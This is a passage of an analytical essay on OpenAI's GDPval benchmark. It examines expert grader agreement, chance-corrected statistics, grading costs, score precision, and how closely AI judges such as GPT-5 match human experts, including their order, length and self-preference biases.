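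In the invented verdicts on the stage plot, for example, attempt A received two wins and a tie, so its three pairs of graders score 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which averages 67%. Attempt B received a win and two losses, and its pairs average 33%. Attempt C received a tie and two losses, and also averages 67%. Averaging the three attempts gives an overall agreement of 56%.

Without ties, three graders can only be unanimous (100%) or split two to one (33%). An average of 70.8% would then mean they were unanimous on 56% of deliverables and split on the other 44%.

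### Allowing for luck

Two graders who tossed coins instead of reading the work would still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement. A kappa of 0 means graders agree no more often than by chance, and 1 means they always agree. If wins and losses are equally common and there are no ties, GDPval's observed agreement of 0.708 gives a kappa of (0.708 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.42.

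That is the highest kappa that 70.8% agreement could correspond to, because any other mix of verdicts makes chance agreement more likely. GPT-5 won 35.5% of its comparisons, tied 3.3% and lost 61.2%. Graders drawing verdicts at random from that mix would agree 53% of the time, so 70.8% agreement would give a kappa of 0.37.

Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa. They wrote that it and similar statistics, such as Krippendorff's alpha, are "less directly applicable" because GDPval's verdicts are ordinal, with a tie ranked between a loss and a win. This is a fair objection to basic kappa, which treats a win and a tie as no closer than a win and a loss, but both statistics have ordinal versions that would have worked. For three ordered verdicts, linearly weighted kappa gives the same partial credit as GDPval's own formula. *MedSkillAudit* (2026) used it for two experts' ranked verdicts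 on add-ons for medical research agents, and found a kappa of only 0.27. Krippendorff's alpha also handles more than two graders and missing verdicts, which suits a project where different experts grade different tasks.

Kappa can be misleading when one verdict dominates. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the original study, won 12.5% of its comparisons. If its work was never better than the human's, and each grader independently preferred it by mistake one time in eight, two graders would agree 78% of the time. Graders choosing verdicts at random in the same proportions would agree just as often, so kappa would be zero even though each grader was right seven times out of eight.

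Chance-corrected agreement can also be low when the work is all of similar quality, even if raters give similar scores. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) reports that experienced assessors' ratings of six counselling sessions were within one point of each other 94% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was only 0.24, partly because the sessions varied so little. Publishing raw agreement, the mix of verdicts and a chance-corrected figure together would avoid most of these problems.

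### What 71% agreement implies about accuracy

Agreement measures how consistent graders are, but it can also be used to estimate how often they are right. The estimate ignores ties and assumes that one deliverable in each pair really is better, that every grader picks it with the same probability p, and that graders make mistakes independently. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so p² + (1 − p)² equals the agreement rate, 0.708. This gives p ≈ 0.82, so under these assumptions a single expert is right about 82% of the time.

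A majority of three graders is right if all three or exactly two are right. The probability of this is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 92%.

Both figures are too high if graders tend to make the same mistakes. For example, an attractive layout could distract all three graders from a wrong total, leading them to agree on the wrong judgment.

Grading mistakes also pull win rates towards 50%. If the AI's deliverable is really better in 30 of 100 comparisons, graders who are right 82% of the time will, on average, credit it with 24.6 of those wins. They will also give it 12.6 of the 70 comparisons that the human should have won, so its measured win rate will be about 37% instead of 30%.

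| Comparisons in which the AI's work is really better | Measured win rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 30% | 37% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 63% |
| 100% | 82% |

Disagreement among graders pulls measured win rates toward 50%, which shrinks the gaps between models by about a third but leaves their order unchanged. Collecting more verdicts makes the measured rate steadier but doesn't remove this pull, because GDPval counts every verdict separately. Counting the majority of three graders as a single verdict would remove about half of it, so a true rate of 30% would be measured as 33%.

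### Why GPT-4o's score doesn't fit

According to this calculation, no model can score below about 18%, because graders would mistakenly give it that many wins. But GPT-4o scored 12.5%, so even if all of its wins were mistakes, graders were wrong about its work no more than 12.5% of the time. The error rate must therefore vary between comparisons and, as one would expect, be lower when one deliverable is plainly worse.

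The calculation also implies a ceiling of about 82%. OpenAI later reported a score of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, which is above that ceiling, but the score includes ties, so it is weaker evidence than GPT-4o's score.

Patwardhan and colleagues also report that experts agreed most about the weaker models. They explain that graders prefer these models' work less often and can more easily tell it from the human work. The higher agreement is consistent with graders making fewer errors, but part of it may be due to chance, since graders are more likely to agree by chance when most verdicts favor the same side.

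In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked short answers from five AI models as correct or incorrect. Raw agreement was highest, at 89.1%, for the weakest model, Gemma 3 4B, which got only 13.6% of the answers right. It was 82.9% for the larger and better Gemma 3 27B. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower for the small model (0.618) than for the large one (0.656). GPT-4o's low win rate is therefore stronger evidence than the agreement rates are that graders make fewer mistakes when judging poor work.

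Because the error rate varies, readers can't use the table to correct published scores. It probably overstates the distortion for very weak models and may understate it for models close to the human standard, where the comparisons are hardest.

### A second opinion on GPT-5's losses

The agreement formula treats all disagreements between a win and a loss alike, whether the graders differ over a font or over a dangerous mistake. The severity ratings of GPT-5's losses help to separate these cases. The other experts who rated them had four options:

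| Rating | Meaning | Share of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud | About 3% |
| Bad | Not fit for use, but not offensive or dangerous | About 26% |
| Acceptable but subpar | Usable, but the human's version was stronger | Nearly half |
| Model better | The second expert disagreed with the original verdict | 23% |

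GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so the 29% of ratings that were bad or catastrophic amount to roughly 18% of all its deliverables, and the catastrophic ratings alone to about 2%. The true shares could be higher because the exercise left out GPT-5's wins. It also left out the human deliverables, so it isn't clear how much worse GPT-5's record is than a professional's.

The 23% is close to what the agreement rate predicts. If two graders disagree on 29.2% of deliverables, then in half of those cases, or 14.6% of all deliverables, the first grader prefers the human's work and the second prefers the model's. Dividing 14.6% by GPT-5's 61% loss rate predicts that a second grader would reverse 24% of its losses. Patwardhan and colleagues note that the 23% is roughly consistent with the agreement between graders.

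Second experts disputed 23% of GPT-5's losses, but they can be wrong too, so some of those losses may have been correct. If graders are right 82% of the time, about 9% of the losses would be mistakes by the first grader, and only about a third of the second experts' objections would be correct.

The experts who gave these second opinions may also have been reluctant to disagree. The fourth option was to "disagree with original expert grader", which revealed the earlier verdict. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading law exams, cites evidence that graders are drawn towards a grade they have already seen. Experts who compared both deliverables without knowing the first verdict might have preferred GPT-5's version more often.

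### Agreement in law and medicine

Lawyers disagree about open-ended work at least as much as GDPval's graders do. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work at three intended levels of quality for 30 legal tasks, and practising attorneys compared the versions in pairs. Individual verdicts matched the intended order 66.9% of the time. If the attorneys' errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, two attorneys would agree on 56% of pairs, compared with 70.8% in GDPval.

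That comparison is rough. All three versions came from the same AI model, so some pairs may have been nearly equal in quality. The intended order may also have been wrong for some tasks, in which case attorneys could agree with one another and still count as mistaken. But when Yang and colleagues pooled the verdicts on each task, they matched the intended order much more closely than individual verdicts did, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, where 1 would be a perfect match.

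Marks for exam essays show a similar pattern. In a 1968 experiment that Nagl describes, 17 law professors in the United States each marked the same set of essays, with no guide to allocating points. A single professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, on a scale where 1 means that grades differ only because the essays do. The average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. When two verdicts are equally common, kappa is nearly the same as this kind of reliability, so GDPval's kappa of 0.42 is somewhat lower than the single professor's 0.58. But essays from a whole class probably vary more in quality than two professional deliverables for the same task, which makes the essays easier to rank consistently.

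In medicine, agreement depends heavily on what experts are asked to judge. The physicians in Philipp and colleagues' study reached 84.1% agreement, with an average kappa of 0.612, without discussion or calibration. But they had a reference answer and only had to decide whether a short answer was medically correct. When the same physicians rated each question's difficulty, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.208, compared with 0.598 for correctness.

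Clinical decisions that involve competing values produce even less agreement. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compared the choices of 25 physicians in 50 cases. Depending on the pair, two physicians made the same choice in 38% to 82% of cases, and the chance-corrected agreement for the whole group was 0.244. The study attributes the disagreement to differences in values rather than error.

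Experts almost always agree on narrow factual checks. *MKA*, a Google DeepMind benchmark (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), applied GDPval's agreement formula to pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether a deliverable contains the right value. Three experts checked each deliverable and agreed 99.8% of the time, compared with the 57.6% expected by chance.

| | Judgment | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
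|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Does the deliverable meet this criterion? | 99.8% | 0.996 |
| Philipp and colleagues | Is this clinical answer correct? | 84.1% | 0.61 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which deliverable is better? | 70.8% | 0.42 at most |
| *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* | Which option should the doctor choose? | 38% to 82%, depending on the pair | 0.24 |

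Expert agreement on GDPval falls between agreement on questions of fact and agreement on questions of values, about where one would expect for a judgment of overall quality. However, a study's position in such a table can depend on how it defines agreement. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians agreed on 67% to 95% of scores, depending on the task. It counted two scores as agreeing if they were within one point on a five-point scale, or within 10% of the maximum on other scales. The percentages would be lower if only identical scores counted.

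GDPval's graders would probably not have agreed more if they had scored each piece of work individually. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five art experts compared paintings in pairs and also scored them individually. They agreed with one another more when comparing, and the difference was largest for overall quality, which had the vaguest criteria.

### Error or taste?

The accuracy calculation so far has treated every disagreement as somebody's mistake, but experts can also disagree because their preferences differ. A technician who prefers a stage plot because she didn't notice that the drummer's microphone is missing has made a mistake, and she would probably admit it. If two technicians have checked both plots and one likes large icons while the other likes more detail, neither is wrong.

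The 70.8% agreement rate could come from experts who have an 18% chance of error on every comparison, or equally from experts who never make mistakes, if 42% of comparisons have an obvious winner and the other 58% are matters of taste on which the profession is evenly divided. The truth is almost certainly a mixture, but three graders per deliverable are too few to determine the proportions, because without ties both explanations predict that the three will be unanimous 56% of the time. Five graders would begin to separate the two explanations, since they would be unanimous 38% of the time if the cause were error and 45% if it were taste.

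The meaning of a win rate depends on why graders disagree. If they make mistakes, a model with a true win rate of 30% could have a measured rate of 37%, which overstates how good it is. If their tastes differ, there is no separate true rate, and 37% is an accurate estimate of how often a randomly chosen professional would prefer the model's work. That is useful to know if one's clients also differ in taste.

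A majority vote among several graders removes many individual mistakes when there is a right answer. When there isn't one, the vote only shows which taste is more common, and reporting a 60–40 split as a simple win would throw information away. Adding graders makes the average more stable in both cases. In one set of counselling sessions in the German study, reliability rose from 0.53 for a single expert to 0.82 for the average of four. The average can still be wrong if the experts share a blind spot.

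Training helps most with graders' mistakes. Graders can learn to open every sheet of a workbook, check the totals and reread the request before deciding. Nagl reports that detailed, task-specific criteria raise agreement between human graders, especially when they come with examples or training. Organizers of high-stakes exams also give graders some scripts with known scores to catch those whose standards are drifting. GDPval could similarly include pairs in which one deliverable contains a serious planted error.

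Training graders to share the same tastes is more dubious, because it would raise the agreement figure but make the win rate reflect the preferences of whoever designed the training. German examination law addresses this danger by forbidding examiners to mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong merely because it differs from the model answer, although they may give fewer points to a weakly argued one.

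Discussion could help show whether two graders disagree because one made a mistake or because their tastes differ. They would need to record their verdicts independently first, then exchange reasons and vote again. If one grader points out a wrong formula and the other changes sides, the disagreement was probably due to a mistake. If both keep their verdicts after checking the same facts, it was more likely a matter of taste. Some graders would defer to a more senior or confident colleague, so the second vote should be private, and the win rate should still use the verdicts from before the discussion.

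## What does expert grading cost, and what precision does it buy?

A grader's first assessment of a GDPval task takes 109 minutes on average and costs $86. Patwardhan and colleagues got the time from their task-monitoring software and priced it at each occupation's median wage, which works out to about $47 an hour. OpenAI didn't publish the total cost of an evaluation, but it can be estimated from these two figures.

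The 1,980 verdicts on one model would take graders about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000. At the same wages, paying professionals to do all 220 tasks once would cost about $79,000, roughly half as much. Grading all seven models in the original study would take an estimated 25,000 hours and cost $1.2 million.

These totals may be too high, because a grader who already knows the request and the human version should need less than 109 minutes for the next comparison. Graders could also rank several models' deliverables in one sitting, reading the files only once. If the average of "over an hour" per comparison includes repeat gradings, one model's evaluation took at least 1,980 hours, or about $94,000 at the same wages.

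The totals may also be too low, because experienced professionals charge more than the median wage. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, which would make a 109-minute grading cost $727. But on 4 December 2026, platforms advertised rates from $24 to $300 an hour for law, medicine and finance work open to US residents, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. At an average of $150 an hour, one model's evaluation would cost about $540,000, not counting recruitment and training.

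Applying the same design to all 1,320 tasks would take six times as many hours and cost six times as much, about 21,600 hours and $1 million per model at median wages. In the ICLR version, Patwardhan and colleagues explain that their budget already kept the test from covering every industry, or every occupation within an industry.

### Finding the graders

With three graders in each of the 44 occupations, OpenAI would need 132 people, each working about 27 hours per model. A panel that was already trained and available could finish in a week, but assembling one can take much longer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relied on 45 scientists to assess reviews of research papers, at about three hours per paper. Recruitment started with cold emails and ran from September 2025 to April 2026. After that long, the model being tested may no longer be its developer's latest.

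A standing pool of experts shortens the wait. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about people who train AI, reports that Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. But someone still has to find the right concierges and audio technicians in that pool and train them for the test.

### How precise is a score of 47.6%?

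Claude Opus 4.1's score of 47.6% for wins or ties would have been slightly different with other tasks, attempts or graders. The standard error is the typical size of that difference, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error for a share p of n independent verdicts as √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.476 and n = 1,980, that is 1.1 percentage points. But the nine verdicts on each task are not independent. If all nine always matched, GDPval would effectively have 220 observations, and the standard error would be 3.4 points. Miller found a threefold increase in practice on DROP, a reading test, after allowing for the many questions that share a passage.

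The agreement between graders narrows the range. If 70.8% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42 between two verdicts on the same deliverable, the standard error for Claude's score is between 1.5 and 2.3 points. The lower figure assumes that the three attempts at a task are unrelated, and the higher that they are as similar as the agreement allows. This gives a margin of error of about 3 to 5 points either way.

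This margin of error holds only if each grader's verdicts are independent of one another. A grader who dislikes AI prose will probably dislike it in every task, which makes the true margin wider.

To calculate confidence intervals for their agreement figures, Patwardhan and colleagues repeatedly resampled the grades for each deliverable but kept the same tasks. The intervals therefore don't show how much agreement would change with a new set of tasks.

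### More tasks or more graders?

A score varies because some tasks suit the model better than others, because its attempts at the same task differ, and because graders disagree about the same attempt. With T tasks, A attempts per task and G graders per attempt, the variance (the square of the standard error) is:

V(task)/T + V(attempt)/(T × A) + V(grader)/(T × A × G)

Miller derives the first two terms for ordinary question sets, and the third comes from applying the same reasoning to graders. Adding tasks shrinks all three terms, but adding graders shrinks only the third.

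The table below uses invented variances of 0.06 for tasks, 0.04 for attempts and 0.15 for graders. They add up to 0.25, the variance of a single win-or-loss verdict when wins and losses are equally likely. The grader variance roughly matches 70.8% agreement between graders, but the split between tasks and attempts is a guess. Costs cover grading only, at $86 a verdict.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Graders per attempt | Verdicts | Grading cost | Standard error |
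|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 1 | 1 | 220 | $19,000 | 3.4 points |
| 220 | 3 | 1 | 660 | $57,000 | 2.4 points |
| 220 | 3 | 3 | 1,980 | $170,000 | 2.0 points |
| 220 | 1 | 9 | 1,980 | $170,000 | 2.3 points |
| 660 | 3 | 1 | 1,980 | $170,000 | 1.4 points |
| 1,320 | 1 | 1 | 1,320 | $114,000 | 1.4 points |

The third row shows OpenAI's design. Dropping two of the three graders would save two-thirds of the grading cost and raise the standard error only from 2.0 to 2.4 points. A single verdict on each of the 1,320 tasks would cost a third less than the current design and be more precise. Adding attempts and graders to the same 220 tasks could not bring the standard error below 1.7 points, because the task term would remain.

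In studies with real ratings, rating more items has mostly worked better than rating each item more times. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it in all 15 settings tested, significantly so in 14. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt that more items are also better for two-way comparisons, given a large enough budget and certain assumptions.

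### When extra verdicts are worth it

The table leaves out the cost of creating new tasks. The human deliverable alone costs $361 on average at median wages, and each task also goes through about five reviews. If every verdict goes to a fresh attempt, the most efficient number of verdicts per task is the square root of (task cost ÷ verdict cost) × (remaining variance ÷ task variance). If a finished task costs $800, another invented figure, the variances above give √((800/86) × (0.19/0.06)), or about five.

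Reusing an $800 task to grade seven models lowers its cost to about $114 per model, and the best number of verdicts per task drops to two. OpenAI has used the gold subset for many models, which strengthens the case for more tasks and fewer verdicts on each.

Producing a new attempt costs far less than grading one. Patwardhan and colleagues' cost ratio implies that GPT-5 produced a deliverable for about 76 cents, compared with $86 to grade it. If the aim is only a precise win rate, it makes sense to have each grader judge a different attempt. A few attempts still need several graders to measure how often graders agree.

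Extra graders are also necessary when the verdict on a single deliverable matters. If one rating has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings as kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.42, three graders reach 0.68, and five are needed to pass 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. *PainterBench* (2026), which tests AI models on drawing, used that threshold and collected 12 ratings per question for each drawing because single ratings of creativity were too unreliable.

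Some research favours many more ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed total number of responses, collecting as many as 100 per item can make a comparison between models more reproducible. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that more ratings per item are needed when the analysis tracks individual raters across items. On one dataset, the best number rose from 40 to 100.

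Part of the conflict probably comes from the choice of metric. The second of these studies uses metrics such as mean absolute error, which measure how far a model's answer is from the human one. Noise in the human answers adds to that error on every item, so more items don't cancel it. A win rate is an average, so grading noise shrinks as tasks are added. But the warning about individual raters still applies to GDPval, because if the same few people judged 600 more tasks, the score would still reflect their biases.

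### Comparing two models

All models in GDPval attempt the same tasks, so the gap between two models' scores is more precise than the separate scores suggest. An unusually weak human deliverable raises both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes much of that effect.

With the invented variances and OpenAI's design, two models tested on separate sets of tasks would need to differ by about 5.6 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A gap of 3.8 points would be enough if they did the same tasks and their task-by-task strengths had a correlation of 0.8. Under either assumption, GPT-5.2 Pro's ten-point lead over GPT-5.2 Thinking on clear wins would be significant, but its three-point lead on wins or ties would not.

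Repeated attempts are more useful for comparing two models than for scoring one. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on many tests and found that, when both models answered the same questions, variation between a model's repeated answers to the same question usually outweighed variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing the results and averaging repeated answers reduced the smallest detectable gap between models from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

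### Five tasks say little about an occupation

Patwardhan and colleagues also published win rates for each occupation, each based on five tasks and 45 verdicts per model. With the same invented variances, the standard error is about 13 points, so a score of 50% for pharmacists would be compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

Ranking the occupations makes this worse, because the highest and lowest scores are partly due to luck. If a model had a true win rate of 50% in all 44 occupations, chance alone would typically put its highest score near 80% and its lowest near 20%. A company deciding whether to use a model for legal work should therefore give very little weight to its score on lawyers' tasks.

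Sector scores are more precise but still rough, with a standard error of about 6 points for 25 tasks. Using the full set's 30 tasks per occupation would reduce the standard error for each occupation to about 5.5 points under OpenAI's design. That is enough to identify occupations where a model is clearly weak, but not to rank the occupations with middling scores.

### How other evaluations save money

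Some evaluations give experts much less time. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that had taken professionals 28.9 hours on average. Three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept each result as at least as good as the human's. Each evaluator had up to 20 minutes per project and took 11.4 on average, so judging one agent on the 230 private projects took about 130 hours of evaluators' time. Short reviews suited these agents because the best succeeded on only 2.5% of projects and most failures were easy to see. Mazeika and colleagues expected more complex AI work to require longer reviews and more experienced evaluators.

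Legal comparisons can be faster still. In Yang and colleagues' study, 51 lawyers made 3,069 judgments in about 242 hours, with a median of 1.9 minutes per pairwise comparison. Yang and colleagues valued the time at $48,500, or about $16 per judgment, using rates of $1,000 an hour for lawyers at partner firms and $125 for those recruited through the data company Snorkel AI. The actual bill was lower because the partner-firm lawyers gave their time through pro bono programmes.

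Quick verdicts may be less thorough, however. Yang and colleagues varied which version was longer and estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better version was associated with length. Longer legal work may be better, but a lawyer who decides in two minutes may also be using length as a shortcut.

Other researchers keep the long reviews and cut the number of cases. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three experts each compared 40 pairs of evaluation plans and code, spending 68 minutes on each pair. The reviews took 136 hours in total, but a result based on 40 cases has a wide margin of error. Zeinali and colleagues cut further, running each task once and using an AI judge for the main results. Human experts checked only 32 comparisons, so the judge's 72% agreement rate with them has a 95% confidence interval of about 56%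 to 87%.

A study can also pay for less grading without losing any majority verdicts. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI research reports, had two annotators label each item independently and used a third only when the two disagreed. If GDPval used majority verdicts, the same rule would require a third grader for only about 29% of attempts, saving nearly a quarter of the grading, or about $40,000 per model.

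Replacing the experts with an AI judge saves the most money. The judge in *DRBench Pro* cost 27 cents per report ($629 for 2,304 reports), about one three-hundredth of GDPval's $86 per verdict. But *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) shows that when a cheap rater's squared error against the experts is greater than roughly the variance of the experts' own scores, the budget is better spent on paying for an expert every time.

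## How closely do AI judges match the experts?

OpenAI's automated grader runs on GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and does the same pairwise comparisons as the experts. It uses a rubric, which the first version of the GDPval paper didn't mention. In the ICLR version, Patwardhan and colleagues explain that experts trained in rubric writing drafted the criteria and a second expert from the task's occupation reviewed them. A model then suggested refinements, and a rubric writer checked each one. The grader therefore saves experts time on grading, but they still have to write and check a rubric for every new task.

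Patwardhan and colleagues mark 12 of the 220 gold tasks as ungradable. The AI grader has no internet access, so it can't grade a task that involves finding and downloading music online. It can run only Python, which rules out three software development tasks that need other languages. It also handles speech transcription and non-voice sounds poorly, and it lacks some of the fonts used in the human deliverables, so these may not display as intended.

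The 12 excluded tasks are only 5% of the gold subset, but they include three of the five software developer tasks. That leaves two for the occupation with the third-largest payroll in the test. The public grading service doesn't seem to have enforced the exclusions. When the developers of Inspect Evals submitted GPT-5's work in October 2025, the service graded 219 of the 220 tasks, including at least 11 of the 12 excluded ones.

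Outside researchers who can't use the service have to change the test. *BRIDGE* (2026), which uses models' performance on tasks to predict how long those tasks take people, had Google's Gemini 3 Pro score GDPval deliverables from 1 to 5 and counted a 4 or 5 as success. Gemini had no human deliverable for comparison, and *BRIDGE* calls the scores "at best a proxy" for expert preferences.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's GDPval grading service still runs. Patwardhan and colleagues were still offering it on their 2026 poster. OpenAI's *Deprecations* list gives shutdown dates of 30 November 2026 for its Evals platform, a separate product for developers, and 11 December 2026 for the first GPT-5 snapshot. Neither notice mentions the GDPval grader or a successor. OpenAI could keep an old model running for its own use. If it moves the grader to a newer model, it will have to regrade old submissions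 before anyone can compare them with new ones.

### Is 66% close to 71%?

Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader's agreement with experts as "within 5%" of the agreement between experts. The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, averaged over three runs, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, a gap of 5.1 percentage points. The gap looks small partly because both figures include agreement by chance. If chance agreement is 50%, experts are 20.8 points above it and the grader is 15.7 points above it, about three-quarters as far.

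The simple error model used earlier for the experts can convert these rates into accuracy. If an expert is right with probability p, the grader is right with probability q, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Setting this to 0.657 and p to 0.82 gives q ≈ 0.74. The grader would then be wrong in 26% of comparisons and an expert in 18%, or about 1.4 times as often.

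A judge could match an expert more often than a second expert does. Under the same assumptions, a judge that was always right would match a single expert 82% of the time, because that is how often the expert is right. The grader's agreement rate is 5 points below a second expert's and about 17 points below a perfect judge's.

The ceiling is lower if experts disagree because of taste. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 42% of comparisons have an obvious winner and the profession is evenly split on the rest. No judge could then match a single expert more than 71% of the time. The grader's 65.7% is closer to this ceiling, but it would mean that the grader gets about 88% of the obvious cases right and picks the wrong deliverable in about one in eight cases where every expert agrees.

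The grader's average agreement with experts, 65.7%, may also be no better than what a rule that always picked the human's work would have achieved. Experts usually preferred the human deliverable, so this rule would have agreed with them on 63% of comparisons involving GPT-5. It would have done slightly worse on Claude Opus 4.1 and better on the weaker models, especially GPT-4o. Over all seven models, it would have averaged at least 60%, and quite possibly more than the grader.

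Such a rule would be useless because it would give every model a score of zero. But a judge that detected AI writing and marked it down could reach a respectable agreement rate in much the same way. A more direct check is to compare the grader's win rate for each model with the experts' win rate for the same deliverables.

### Mistakes that don't average out

If the grader's extra mistakes were random, they would do limited harm. They would pull win rates further towards 50%, so a true ten-point gap between two models that appears as 6.5 points in the experts' verdicts would appear as 4.9 points in the grader's. The models would stay in the same order, and collecting more of the grader's cheap verdicts could make up for some of the lost precision.

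The grader is a single judge with consistent biases, so running it more often repeats the same errors. Suppose two models each deserve to win 40% of their comparisons, but the grader misses the faults in a tenth of one model's losing deliverables because of how that model writes. That model will score 46%, whether the grader gives 2,000 verdicts or 200,000.

Using several AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) collected verdicts from three language models on 84 cases in which a judge called Jev Choice was confidently wrong. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated the wrong answer. Taking the median of the three verdicts corrected only two of the 84 mistakes. In all seven of the study's sets of cases with ratings on an ordered scale, the AI judges agreed with one another more than with the reference ratings.

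Agreement among AI judges is weak evidence that they are right. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic judged other models' answers to legal tasks for magistrates. Their rankings were almost identical, with a concordance of 0.984, where 1 is perfect. *Magis-Bench* interprets this as a sign that the judges respond to real differences in quality. They probably do, but the rankings would also match if all four judges liked the same polished style.

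AI judges can also produce nearly identical rankings while disagreeing about many individual cases. The 19 AI judges in *JudgeProfile* (2026) agreed on which response was better overall only 77% of the time when each judged once. Many of these disagreements cancel out when a ranking averages hundreds of verdicts, but averaging does not remove the effect of habits that the judges share.

### Does GPT-5 favour its own family?

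Patwardhan and colleagues found that the grader agreed less with experts when it assessed capable OpenAI models. They link this to a 2024 finding by Panickssery and colleagues that models often favour their own responses.

Lower agreement alone doesn't prove self-preference, because experts also find the work of better models harder to judge. The gap between the grader's agreement rate and the experts' own is stronger evidence, since it was smallest for models from other companies. Difficulty affects both the grader and the experts, so it doesn't easily explain why the gap is wider for OpenAI's models. But agreement rates don't show whether the grader overrated or underrated GPT-5, since either would make it disagree with the experts.

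In the Inspect Evals run, OpenAI's grader scored GPT-5 about 14 points higher than experts had in OpenAI's own run, with ties counted as half a win. Under the error model, random mistakes by a grader with 74% accuracy would explain about four of those points. The other ten exceed the run's margin of error and could come from self-preference, the different tools the model had, or both.

OpenAI could tell the explanations apart by having GPT-5, Claude and Gemini judge the same deliverables from all three companies, alongside experts. If each judge overrated its own company's work compared with the experts, that would be self-preference. If all three overrated GPT-5, the cause would more likely be something in GPT-5's style that AI judges generally reward.

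Some uses of AI judges avoid this problem. Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-5 choose the best of four of its own attempts, so any bias toward its own work gave none of them an advantage.

### Order, length and confident style

Researchers have used language models to compare two other models' answers for only a few years. An early paper on the method, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), also considered having the judge score one answer at a time. But such scores might miss subtle differences between answers, and they would probably change more than comparisons if the judge model were replaced.

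Researchers have since found that the order, length and style of the answers can bias AI judges. Order is the easiest to correct for. A judge that favors the first deliverable will underrate the model if the human's always comes first. Shuffling the order turns that bias into random noise. Judging each pair twice, with the order swapped, works even better, because a verdict that flips must depend at least partly on position or chance and can be counted as a tie. This doubles the cost, but AI judges are cheap enough that it matters little.

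The effects of length and style are harder to remove because they are part of the deliverable, whichever position it appears in. A longer legal memo may be padded, or it may cover an issue that the shorter one missed. A memo that confidently states a wrong figure can also look more professional than one that admits the figure is uncertain, and the judge has to check the source to catch the error. Humans have the same weakness. In *JudgmentBench*, much of the lawyers' preference for better work was correlated with length.

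In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested the effect of one stylistic flaw in a controlled experiment. Some models fail to stop after their final answer and repeat parts of it, which Remeli and Hardt call echo. They added echo to one response in each pair by appending the question and answer three more times. When both responses were right or both were wrong, this cut the chance that OpenAI's o3 would choose the altered one from 65% to 29%. When only one was right, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

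So o3 relied on tidiness mainly when it couldn't choose by correctness. This is only partly reassuring for GDPval, because deliverables from a professional and a leading model will often both be usable, and the judge may then choose between them using the same kind of surface cue.

An AI judge is also more likely to be swayed by appearance if it only reads what it is given. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews judges that base their verdicts on explicit checks instead. Such a judge could turn the stage plot PDF into an image, count the wedges and confirm that they run counterclockwise from stage right. OpenAI's grader already has tools for analysing files, but it matches experts only 66% of the time. Tools can find a wrong total or a missing microphone, but they don't show how much a working technician would care about the error.

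Panels of judges from different companies should reduce self-preference, because no single model family's preferences decide the result. They do little to correct biases that all the judges share, as the repeated mistakes in the Jev Choice study show.

These biases are easy to run into. *EuroExec* (2026), which has experts grade AI models on decisions that European executives face, tried a single leading model as the judge and saw the behaviour described in earlier research on the first attempt. But it also acknowledges a serious drawback of human grading. Once the experts have moved on, adding a new model to the results requires repeating the study with a new panel.

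### Fields where AI judges do better, and worse

On some expert work, AI judges agree with experts at least as often as experts agree with one another. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had GPT-5.5 compare ten pairs of AI-written research reports that human experts also compared. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 58% of the time. It also agreed with the majority of five experts on eight of the ten pairs.

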